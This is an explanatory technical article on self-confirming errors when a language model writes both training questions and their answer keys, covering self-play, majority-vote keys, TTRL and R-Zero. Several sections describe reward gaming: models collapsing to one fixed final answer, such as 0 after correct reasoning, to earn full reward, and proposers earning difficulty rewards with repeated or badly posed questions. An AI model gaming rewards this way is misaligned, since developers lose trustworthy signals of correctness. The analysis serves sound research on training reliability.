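# Self-confirming errors when one model writes both the question and the answer key

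## What happens when one model writes both the question and the answer key

Developers train and test large language models on tasks, each of which consists of a problem stated in words and a way to tell right responses from wrong ones. For a long time, people supplied both parts by collecting exam questions, writing programming exercises and recording the expected answers. Language models now do a growing share of this work. In the case discussed here, one model writes both the problem and its answer, and developers then use the pair to train or test that same model.

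The *answer key* is the answer, from any source, used to mark a response right or wrong. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not the key matches it. The *proposer* is the model or role that writes the tasks, and the *solver* is the model or role that answers them. *Self-play* is training in which one model, or copies of it, plays both roles.

The key can differ from the ground truth without anyone noticing. Take the question "How many prices in [4, 7, 9, 7] are at most 7?" The true answer is 3, counting the 4 and the two 7s. Suppose a model reads "at most" as "below". As proposer, it counts only the 4 and writes the key 1. As solver, it misreads the phrase the same way and answers 1. The answer matches the key and is scored as correct, while 3 would be scored as wrong. This is a *self-confirming error*, a mistake that shapes both the key and the response, so that the check marks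 the mistaken response correct.

Computing the answer key with a program does not protect against a misreading if the model writes the same misreading into the program. If the question calls for `price <= 7` and the model writes `price < 7`, running the code returns the misread count. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, deliberately trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to make this mistake, which then appeared in about 92% of its answers to test items. Next, the model wrote counting tasks and programs to compute their keys, and trained on its own answers that matched those keys. In the first round, the key was the misread count on all 431 tasks where the researchers could check it. After three rounds, the share of true answers was 3% or lower in all four runs. They call the result close to a manipulation check because they had planted the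 misreading in the model's programs as well as its answers. The result shows that running code cannot correct a misreading already in it, but not how often models acquire such misreadings unaided.

### Four common forms

Self-play training is the purest form of this setup. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the only human input is one prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model writes a question as the proposer and attempts it several times as the solver, and training updates both roles. On test sets that neither role had written, a three-billion-parameter model improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. R-Zero and Absolute Zero follow the same plan, with R-Zero taking its answer keys from a vote and Absolute Zero taking them from running code.

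Developers also have models produce question-answer pairs in bulk as training data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pipeline for search questions. One agent uses search tools to explore an obscure subject and writes a question and answer from what it finds. Other agents, using different versions of the model and different instructions, attempt the question. A verification agent, also equipped with search, decides which pairs to keep. DeepSeek used 50,275 search tasks with synthesized prompts.

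A model-written benchmark is used to measure models, so an error in it distorts a published score instead of a model's weights. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, uses an automatic generator to propose tasks that a realistic user might want done. The system then links each task to a program that can inspect the outcome, and extends that program if it cannot yet read the relevant state.

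In the last form, a coding assistant writes a function and then the tests for it, so it produces both the answer and the key. Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method. For programming problems, the proposer writes five unit tests (small checks of a program's output on given inputs), and the solver's reward is the fraction its code passes.

### Why developers use it

Writing good tasks by hand is slow because the instruction, starting configuration and reward must all match on initial conditions and completion criteria, according to *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces. A model can write tasks cheaply. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) reports 37,484 command-line tasks at about $50 per thousand accepted. The tasks also got harder as they were lengthened over fifteen rounds, and the share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve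 within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are exhausting most high-quality sources of human data, and presents self-play as a way to keep producing experience to learn from. The survey finds that existing studies are concentrated in domains such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result. Self-play can work in those domains. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam after training on tasks it had proposed itself, with an interpreter supplying the labels.

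Laboratories describe this practice in their reports. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same training algorithm and credits essentially all the gains from this stage of training to better synthesized data and environments. According to the report, the model is beginning to construct its own training tasks, though the ability "remains far from perfect". DeepSeek trains it to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), Kimi K3 fills the agent roles in a pipeline that turns machine-learning theory papers into tasks, and the developers record it both building and solving the tasks. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) has a "self-evolving" system that converts user-contributed skill descriptions into tasks with automatic verifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is less specific, listing "synthetic data generated by other models" among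 the training data, a category much broader than tasks with answer keys.

### How a mark becomes training

In *reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward*, the solver produces several responses to a question, and a check scores each one 1 or 0. In a common version, training then adjusts the model's weights to make responses that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. The score is the only information training receives about whether a response is correct, so if the answer key is wrong, training adjusts the weights just as strongly in the wrong direction.

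*Fine-tuning on selected samples* is simpler. The developer samples several attempts, discards those that don't match the answer key, and trains the model to imitate the rest. Chauhan and colleagues used this method, sampling eight attempts per task and keeping at most two distinct solutions that matched the key.

Chen and colleagues considered using the proposer's own solution as the answer key but decided against it, because proposer and solver start from the same pretrained model and there is "no inherent reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's." For arithmetic and algebra, they instead used *majority voting*, which samples several answers, takes the most common one as the key, and rewards every response that matches it.

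A *difficulty filter* selects tasks that are worth training on. When every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, all responses earn the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring one over another. Chauhan and colleagues therefore kept only tasks with one to seven matches in eight attempts. *MetaResearcher* (2026) removes tasks, or moves them to another difficulty level, when a reference model's success score over eight attempts is above 0.9 or below 0.05.

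The filter counts matches with the key, though. In the "at most" example, suppose that seven of eight attempts read the phrase as "below" and answer 1, while the other miscounts and answers 2. Seven answers match the false key of 1, so the filter keeps the task. If the key were the correct answer, 3, none would match and the filter would discard the task as too hard.

### Random slips and stable misconceptions

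Not every mistake confirms itself. A *random slip*, such as dropping a digit or losing track of a place in a list, usually changes from one attempt to the next, while a *stable misconception* stays the same.

Suppose a model understands "at most" but miscounts 20% of the time, giving each of the four wrong counts (0, 1, 2 and 4) on 5% of attempts. If one attempt supplies the key and an independent attempt supplies the response, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they agree on a wrong count with probability 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. Agreement is then good evidence of correctness. If a model instead misreads the phrase on 92% of attempts, the key and response agree on the misread count with probability 0.92² ≈ 0.85, so agreement shows little more than that the model is consistent.

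Chauhan and colleagues observed both patterns. Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the untrained model gave 55 and made the same kind of mistake on 61% of samples. When the model wrote keys by stating what its programs would print, without running them, 60 tasks in one round depended on the rounding rule. Of those keys, 22 were correct, 14 followed the false rule and 24 were wrong in some other way. After training on such a mixture, the model followed the false rule slightly more often in one run (67%) and much less often in another (42%). The "at most" keys, by contrast, were wrong in the same way every time.

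Training on those uniformly wrong keys had mixed effects on how often the model gave the planted misreading. Where the planting was weaker, the rate rose from 75% to 83% in one run and 88% in the other, mainly because training removed some of the counting slips that had led to other wrong answers. Where the planting was stronger, the rate fell from about 92% to 81%, but other wrong answers accounted for the entire difference.

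### Where error enters

The question itself may be faulty. In *FinEvo* (2026), which generates spreadsheet tasks from financial models, only 27 of 110 candidates were valid at the first count, and the total reached 95 only in the third round of repair. Many faults are harder to notice than an unsolvable task. DeepSeek-V3.2's published example asks for a travel plan in which the restaurant rules depend on the hotel's price, with one rule for hotels at 500–800 yuan and a looser one for hotels at 200–500. A hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls under both, so the checking program's handling of that boundary determines the answer key. *SKT* (2026), a pipeline for training agents to use written skills, acknowledges that "deterministic checks cannot establish whether a task is semantically well posed", and uses another agent to judge this. K2-Horizon has a "cold solver" attempt each task from its text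 alone and report missing assumptions or ambiguous readings. Since Kimi K3 fills the agent roles, a phrase that it misreads every time would presumably go unreported.

Errors in the answer key are harder to see, because the usual safeguard is agreement between two things the model wrote. For its general agent tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 has one agent write the task, a solution function and a verification function. If the verification function rejects the solution, the agent edits one or the other until the solution passes. DeepSeek then kept only the 4,417 tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50, the model used to write the tasks scored 12% and the best closed model scored 62%. The report takes this as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but it could also mean that some checkers reject good answers. UI-Mate requires that a verifier give 0 to the untouched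 starting state and 1 to the reference solution, but treats this only as a test of internal consistency, which the "at most 7" key would easily pass. It adds a second stage to check whether the verifier captures the instruction.

Judging an answer is a separate step from writing the key, and it can introduce its own errors. A checking program may compare the wrong things, and a model acting as judge may accept a persuasive wrong answer. *Veritas* (2026), which studies how to generate verifiers for agent tasks, warns that with a flawed verifier "the loop optimizes the flaw rather than the task". Its own generated verifiers erred mostly by rejecting correct solutions, which is somewhat reassuring, but in a self-confirming error the check accepts a wrong answer and also rejects the correct one.

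Selection can let errors through even when most keys are correct. In the first round of one "at most" run, 22 tasks on that topic passed the difficulty filter, and 21 of them had the misread key. DeepSeek's search pipeline keeps a question only if the verification agent finds the key correct and every rival answer wrong. When the key is false, the rival answers also tend to all disagree with it, so only the verification agent can catch the error. A proposer may also never write the task that would expose its misconception.

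### Two precedents

A similar problem arose in image classification before it arose in language models. In pseudo-labelling, a network learns from a few images with human labels and many without, using its own predictions as labels for the rest. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe *confirmation bias*, in which the network overfits to its own incorrect labels, grows more confident in them, and resists later correction. With 4,000 human labels, the naive method had an error of 11.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Blending pairs of images and their labels during training, which makes the network less confident, cut this to 7.2%. With only 500 human labels, the error was 32.1% even with blending. They then guaranteed a minimum number of human-labelled images in every training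 batch, so that the network always had some correct answers to learn from. A language model that writes its own tasks can get the question wrong as well as the label, whereas the photographs in this study came from outside the network.

Software engineers call the other half of the difficulty the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) compare oracles with an imaginary ground-truth oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. The key of 1 in the "at most" example produces an oracle that is neither. Barr and colleagues note that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically and far less effort on deciding what the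 outputs should be. When specifications, documentation and earlier versions of the program don't settle the matter, the expected answers have to come from a person who knows the informal norms and expectations around the software. Much of the work they survey tries to reduce the time that person spends on testing.

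## Answer keys made by majority vote

Majority voting lets a developer make answer keys when nobody can supply the answers. Most experiments with these *majority-vote keys* take their questions from existing mathematics competitions, so the questions are generally sound and any error comes from the key or the later training.

### Training on the test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without using the answers. They call the method *test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL. For each question it has four steps:

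1. The model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common final answer becomes the key.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training uses 32 of the responses to make matching ones more probable and the others less probable.

The updated model then votes again, so the key can change from one round to the next.

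Training on majority-vote answers raised the average accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and the training curve came close to that of a run that used the correct answers. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

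Many of the keys behind these gains were wrong. On AIME 2024, the first votes gave the correct answer to only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answer would have produced. Zuo and colleagues call this effect "Lucky Hit". Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Three responses give 7, one gives the true answer, 12, and the other six give six different wrong numbers. The vote makes 7 the key, but the six scattered answers still correctly receive 0, so six of the ten rewards are right. The untrained model's AIME responses were similarly scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of its predictions.

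However, most of those correct rewards are zeros. In the example, all three rewards of 1 go to the answer 7, and the one response that answered 12 gets 0. Training therefore makes the model more likely to answer 7 on this question, even though most of the rewards were correct.

### What more votes converge on

The usual case for voting assumes that each response is independently correct with some probability p above 0.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that the majority of N responses is correct:

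P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from N/2 (rounded up) to N

If votes are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three gives the right key 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 gives it about 98% of the time. The probability approaches 1 as more votes are added. If each vote is right only 40% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, adding votes makes the right key less likely, and 101 votes give it about 2% of the time.

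When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.40, and the rest is scattered across other answers. The wrong answer wins outright in about 81% of 64-response votes and in nearly all 1,000-response votes. More votes give a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. If a model reads "at most" as "below" on 92% of attempts, as in the earlier example, extra votes make the misread count more likely to win.

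*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports voting accuracy before any training (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the voted answer was right 33.2% of the time with two votes and 50.8% with 1,024. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy peaked at 38.4% with 32 votes and was 37.3% with 1,024. The paper labels the test AIME 2024, but its scores after training match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, a different competition.

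### How a lead becomes near-certainty

A single vote only identifies the most common answer, but training on the result widens that answer's lead. He et al. calculate by how much, using a common training objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a small β permits large changes.

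For a fixed key, the best solution multiplies the probability of every matching response by e^(1/β), leaves the other responses alone, and then rescales so that everything sums to 1. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, afterwards it has

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the paper's notation, p is p_maj at round k and p′ is p*_maj at round k + 1, where the asterisk marks the optimum for that round. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct.

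If β = 0.5, then e^(1/β) is about 7.39. A wrong answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.60), or about 0.83, after one full update and to about 0.97 after a second. Over the same two updates, a correct answer that starts at 0.30 falls to about 0.08 and then 0.01.

The wrong answer's probability rises from 0.83 to 0.97 only if the developer replaces the reference model with the updated one after the first round. Otherwise, the optimum stays at 0.83 however long training continues. Real updates also cover only part of the distance to the optimum. If each covers half, the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.62 and then to 0.77. The default experiments by He and colleagues use no penalty, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how fast the probability rises in those runs.

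Their sharpening theorem extends the calculation to many rounds. Under two assumptions, the majority answer's probability converges to 1 and every other answer's falls to 0:

- *Majority stability*: the answer that wins the first vote wins every later vote. This is more plausible with many samples, since a small vote can change winner by chance.
- *Effective learning*: each update raises the majority answer's probability. The proof needs slightly more than this, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. Otherwise the increases could shrink so quickly that the probability levels off below 1.

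In the theorem, the remaining gap to 1 shrinks at the rate e^(−1/β) only if every update reaches its optimum. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition, in which a majority-vote reward drives the model's most likely answer to probability 1 whether or not it is correct.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per vote. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the responses. It stayed the same throughout training on all four problems, and its share exceeded 98% after 50 steps. An answer can evidently become fixed from a very small lead. In a related test on 25 separate problems, they rewarded the model's confidence in its whole response instead of agreement with the majority. Training strengthened the model's initial preference on 22 problems and changed whether its top answer was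 correct on only the other three.

The theorem describes one question at a time, though, and training on one question can change the answers to others. If training only made the model settle on its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy could not exceed that of the original model's vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would have stayed near 37%. Instead, its single responses reached 48.9% after TTRL, and those of the 7B model reached 68.1%, compared with a voting accuracy of 50.8%. On some questions, the majority must have moved from a wrong answer to the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader claim that such methods only amplify the answers the model was already most likely to give.

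### Gains followed by collapse

The same influence between questions can also do damage. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys set by majority vote among 32 responses per question. When trained on MATH or past AIME papers, two collections of competition problems, the model matched the peak accuracy it reached with correct answers. When it was trained on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as with correct answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply just as the reward jumped. The researchers found that the outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

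A model that gives the same final answer to every question gets a perfect score, because every response matches the majority answer used as the key. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two examples from a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions, one about preparing a sucrose solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both, the reasoning reaches the correct result (68.4 g of sucrose, and the torque divided by the friction constant), but the model then gives 0 as its final answer and gets the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same habit of answering 0 after correct reasoning. Training on agreement created these shared errors. They differ from a stable misconception, such as the misreading of "at most", because the model's working contains the right answer.

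He et al. looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a version of DAPO with about 17,000 problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct answers on all three tests. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

The researchers also tested four rewards based on the model's confidence, which need no answer key. Each failed in a different way. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next word, produced repetitive text. Majority voting was one of the two methods that degraded most slowly.

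Training collapsed sooner when more responses voted on each question. Runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably, but He and colleagues argue that it also strengthens the push towards that answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When the researchers combined their most stable settings, training still collapsed at around step 1,000, after roughly four passes.

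They conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes further than their results. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run. The experiments do show that collapse is common and that its timing depends heavily on the starting model.

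He and colleagues measure this variation with the *Model Collapse Step*, the training step at which fewer than 1% of rewards agree with those that the true answers would give. Agreement can fall that low because a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns a reward of 1 every time when it should earn 0. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. In the fastest version of the test, the seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 195, and the comparison used 1.19 billion tokens instead of the 6.66 billion needed for full training runs. The measure's definition requires correct answers to check the rewards against, although He and colleagues list it as needing none.

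Some remedies worked in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. They stopped training at the peak, which they located using correct answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems. They also had the original model vote once and kept those keys fixed, which made training much more stable with similar accuracy. Fixed keys can be just as wrong as changing ones, but the model can't alter them by giving more uniform answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they chose that third by how strongly the votes agreed.

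### Correct answers lost along the way

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at particular questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL training with three models. In its main breakdown, 44.5% of problems were reliably solved throughout, accuracy fell substantially on 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

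The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the two categories have different thresholds. A problem counts as degraded if at least half the responses were correct at first and that share then fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as learned only if it goes from under 15% correct to at least 50%, so a problem that improves from 30% to 90% is in neither group.

Lin and colleagues use the term *Correct-Answer Extinction Window* for the early period of training when the correct answer still competes for the majority. They looked at the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually got worse at or never solved. At the start of training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems, but by the final third it won almost none. Each time a wrong answer wins, training makes the correct one less probable and so less likely to win the next vote.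 After a wrong answer had taken over, the correct one rarely regained the majority.

The *flip rate*, the share of recent rounds in which the majority answer changed, is a useful warning sign that a developer can calculate without knowing the correct answers. It rises while the votes are split between answers and falls once one answer dominates. A falling flip rate doesn't by itself show whether the dominant answer is right.

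Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate in three ways. It reduces rewards while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to any losing answer with a substantial share of the votes (eight votes in their settings), and often skips updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. With this method, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 28.0% of MATH-500 problems, down from 60.2%, under a broader definition that includes smaller declines. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 52.1% under TTRL.

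Some of the Llama figures are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report that under ordinary TTRL, only 2.8% of MATH-500 problems stayed reliably right, and accuracy on the degraded ones fell by 63 points on average. Given those figures, final accuracy could be at most about 31%, well below the reported 52.1%. The higher score may come from an earlier point in training.

The damage also varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, 13.8% of problems degraded for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably. But a stronger starting model doesn't guarantee stability. On the much larger DAPO set, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

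TTRL-Guard can protect a correct answer only if the model still produces it fairly often. If a misreading appears on 92% of attempts, the correct answer would average only about five votes out of 64 even if every other attempt were right, so it would usually fall short of the eight it needs. The small reward also goes to popular wrong answers as readily as to correct ones. Most related methods have a similar limit. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that answer frequency remains central to most of them, either for making the key or for estimating confidence in it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

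### Better scores from wrong keys

Wrong keys don't always make a model worse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed.

They then selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong despite having more than 40% of 64 votes. In a few early training steps, the majority answer was correct on one or two problems. After 100 steps, every answer key was wrong and the model was converging on those wrong answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

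He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model memorise particular answers without changing how it handles other questions. In support, they found that training on 32 random problems moved the model only about half as far from its starting point as training on 512 did. The kind of error may also matter. Wrong answers to 32 unrelated competition problems probably have little in common, so the model has no single false rule to learn from them, whereas the "at most" keys in the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues all followed the same false rule. The 32-problem result is good evidence that a few unrelated wrong keys can be harmless on other questions, but it doesn't show that keys with a shared misconception would be.

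Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or favoured incorrect answers. Models from other families often gained little or nothing from the same rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so training must have made the models use abilities they already had more often. A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the answer keys, and much of the research on majority voting uses Qwen models.

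Part of the improvement may come from how a model presents its answers. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens (word fragments) to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before stating an answer gets no credit for correct reasoning. Training on agreement encourages the model to finish with an answer that a program can read, a habit it could learn even from a wrong key. Zuo and colleagues don't separate this effect from better reasoning.

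In R-Zero, benchmark scores rose over successive rounds while the voted keys became less accurate. A benchmark score therefore can't replace a direct comparison of the keys with independently established answers.

The training method can also determine whether a majority-vote key helps or hurts. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, had Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that reads images, identify product features such as the pattern on a suitcase. The model answered each question seven times, and Kulkarni kept only questions on which more than half the responses agreed. The model's starting accuracy was 75.1% on 7,145 manually verified test items. Training it to imitate the majority responses lowered accuracy to 66.5%, while training it to prefer majority responses over minority ones, with keys made by the same rule, raised accuracy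 to 85.7%. As the number of unlabelled products grew from 1,000 to 5,000, accuracy with imitation fell from 78.5% to 66%, and accuracy with preference training rose from 81.6% to 85.7%.

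## How the model chooses its questions

In full self-play, unlike in most of the voting experiments above, the model also writes the questions, so developers need a measure of question quality to train the proposer. Nobody can read thousands of new questions every round, so developers usually judge the questions by how the solver responds to them.

A proposer without this kind of training tends to write tasks that are too easy. An early sample task from the coding experiment by Chen and colleagues was to square every number in a list, which takes one line of code. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write formal proofs and found that a fixed proposer soon ran short of useful problems. The solver quickly mastered the kinds of problem the proposer tended to write, and the number suitable for training kept falling.

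Rewarding the proposer for difficulty prevents this, but the proposer can earn the reward without writing a new, difficult question. It can repeat a question that worked before, or write one that the solver answers inconsistently only because it is badly posed.

### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model, a proposer (which they call the Challenger) and a solver. A round has four steps:

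1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times to set a majority-vote key. Training rewards the proposer for questions that split the solver's answers.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times to set the key.
3. A difficulty filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the key.
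4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions and their keys.

The main part of the proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The reward peaks at 1 when p = 0.5. It falls to 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 at p = 0.9, and to 0 when all ten answers agree. The formula does not use the true answer. The proposer is prompted for a final answer as well as a question, but the answer key comes from the solver's vote.

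The repetition penalty discourages near-copies. It groups similar questions in a batch into clusters, using BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share. It then subtracts the cluster's share of the batch from each question's reward. If 20 questions in a batch of 100 form one cluster, each loses 0.2, which would cancel the whole reward for a question with p = 0.9.

### Higher scores from less accurate keys

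Huang and colleagues ran most of their analysis on Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| | Correct keys (GPT-4o as annotator) | Correct keys (Gemini as annotator) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| Round 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| Round 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| Round 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
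| Round 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 |

The early gains are real and came partly from training the proposer, since a solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer reached only 45.0. R-Zero also helped when human-labelled problems were available. Fine-tuning the base model on those problems alone gave 49.0, while running R-Zero before fine-tuning gave 51.3 at best.

Meanwhile, the keys became less accurate. The GPT-4o figures are based on samples of 200 questions per round and on the assumption that GPT-4o is a perfect annotator. Each figure could be off by about six points because of the sample size, so the last drop, from 69% to 63%, could be chance, but the overall fall from 79% to 63% is too large for that. Gemini's figures were lower in every round and showed the same downward trend. Both checks can also count a key as correct when the question has no valid answer, because the annotator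 may still supply an answer that happens to match the key.

Removing either safeguard made the results worse. Without the repetition penalty, the mathematics score after three rounds was 45.8 instead of 49.1, and the average on general reasoning tests was 28.7 instead of 31.2. Without the difficulty filter, the scores were 47.4 and 26.7. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also removes ambiguous questions, because these produce scattered answers. The filter does remove a question that gets ten different answers, but a question with two plausible readings can split the answers five to five and pass.

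The gains didn't last. The 4B model's score dropped in round four, and smaller models peaked after one or two rounds, though all of them stayed above their starting scores. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the 4B model ended at 42.9, almost back where it began.

False keys probably explain only part of the decline. A 0.6B model started to get worse when 71% of its keys were correct, whereas the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

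They also tried a single model, with shared weights, in both roles. By Gemini's labels, only 33% of its answer keys were correct in round three, compared with 49% for the two-model version, and its mathematics score peaked after one round. They suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. But the single model also wrote different questions, so its keys may have been worse partly because those questions were harder or less clear.

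### Why the best-rewarded questions have unreliable keys

There is a good argument for training on questions that the solver gets right half the time. If a response is correct with probability p, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9. Huang and colleagues draw on earlier work that relates this variance to how much the solver can still learn:

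D ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current solver and an optimal one, and β is a fixed training setting. A higher variance therefore guarantees more room for improvement.

In that argument, p is the probability of being correct. R-Zero can't measure p, so it uses agreement with the majority answer. The two are the same when the majority answer is right, but when it is wrong, the solver may almost never be correct.

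R-Zero gives its highest rewards to questions whose answer keys are least reliable. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question on 40% of attempts and one particular wrong answer on 35%, with the rest scattered. In a vote among ten attempts, the wrong answer beats the right one about 36% of the time and ties with it another 14%. The largest group will usually be four or five answers, so the proposer earns 0.8 or 1. If the solver instead gets a question right on 90% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the other 10%, the wrong answer wins about one vote in 7,000, but the proposer typically earns 0.2.

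This gets harder to avoid as training goes on. Sharpening makes the solver's answers to ordinary questions nearly unanimous, so the proposer gets less reward for those questions. The questions that still produce different answers are increasingly likely to be very hard or badly posed. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the solver became so consistent that it solved most problems on every attempt or on none, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from.

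Questions that would expose a stable misconception earn little reward. If the solver misreads "at most" on 92% of attempts, as in the earlier example, a simple question using the phrase has an expected agreement of about 0.92 and earns the proposer only about 0.16. The filter discards questions on which at least eight of the ten answers match, which would happen here about 96% of the time. R-Zero thus treats the question like one the solver has already mastered. The misreading can still enter the training data if another part of the question makes the answers disagree. If the same count is one step in a long calculation, errors in other steps might lower the agreement to 60%, and the question would then pass the filter with an answer key based on the misreading.

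Later methods have kept much of this design. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses R-Zero's reward and repetition penalty, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several variants of the solver. An ambiguous question could also produce this disagreement. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes more of the design. It rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task moves the solver, and it checks answers with Python or the proof checker Lean instead of a vote.

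### Hard questions and broken questions

Li, He and colleagues print examples from five rounds of self-play to show the questions getting harder. Several of them have no answer:

- *Round one*: find the smallest n for which n² has twice as many divisors as n. A square always has an odd number of divisors, and twice any whole number is even, so no such n exists.
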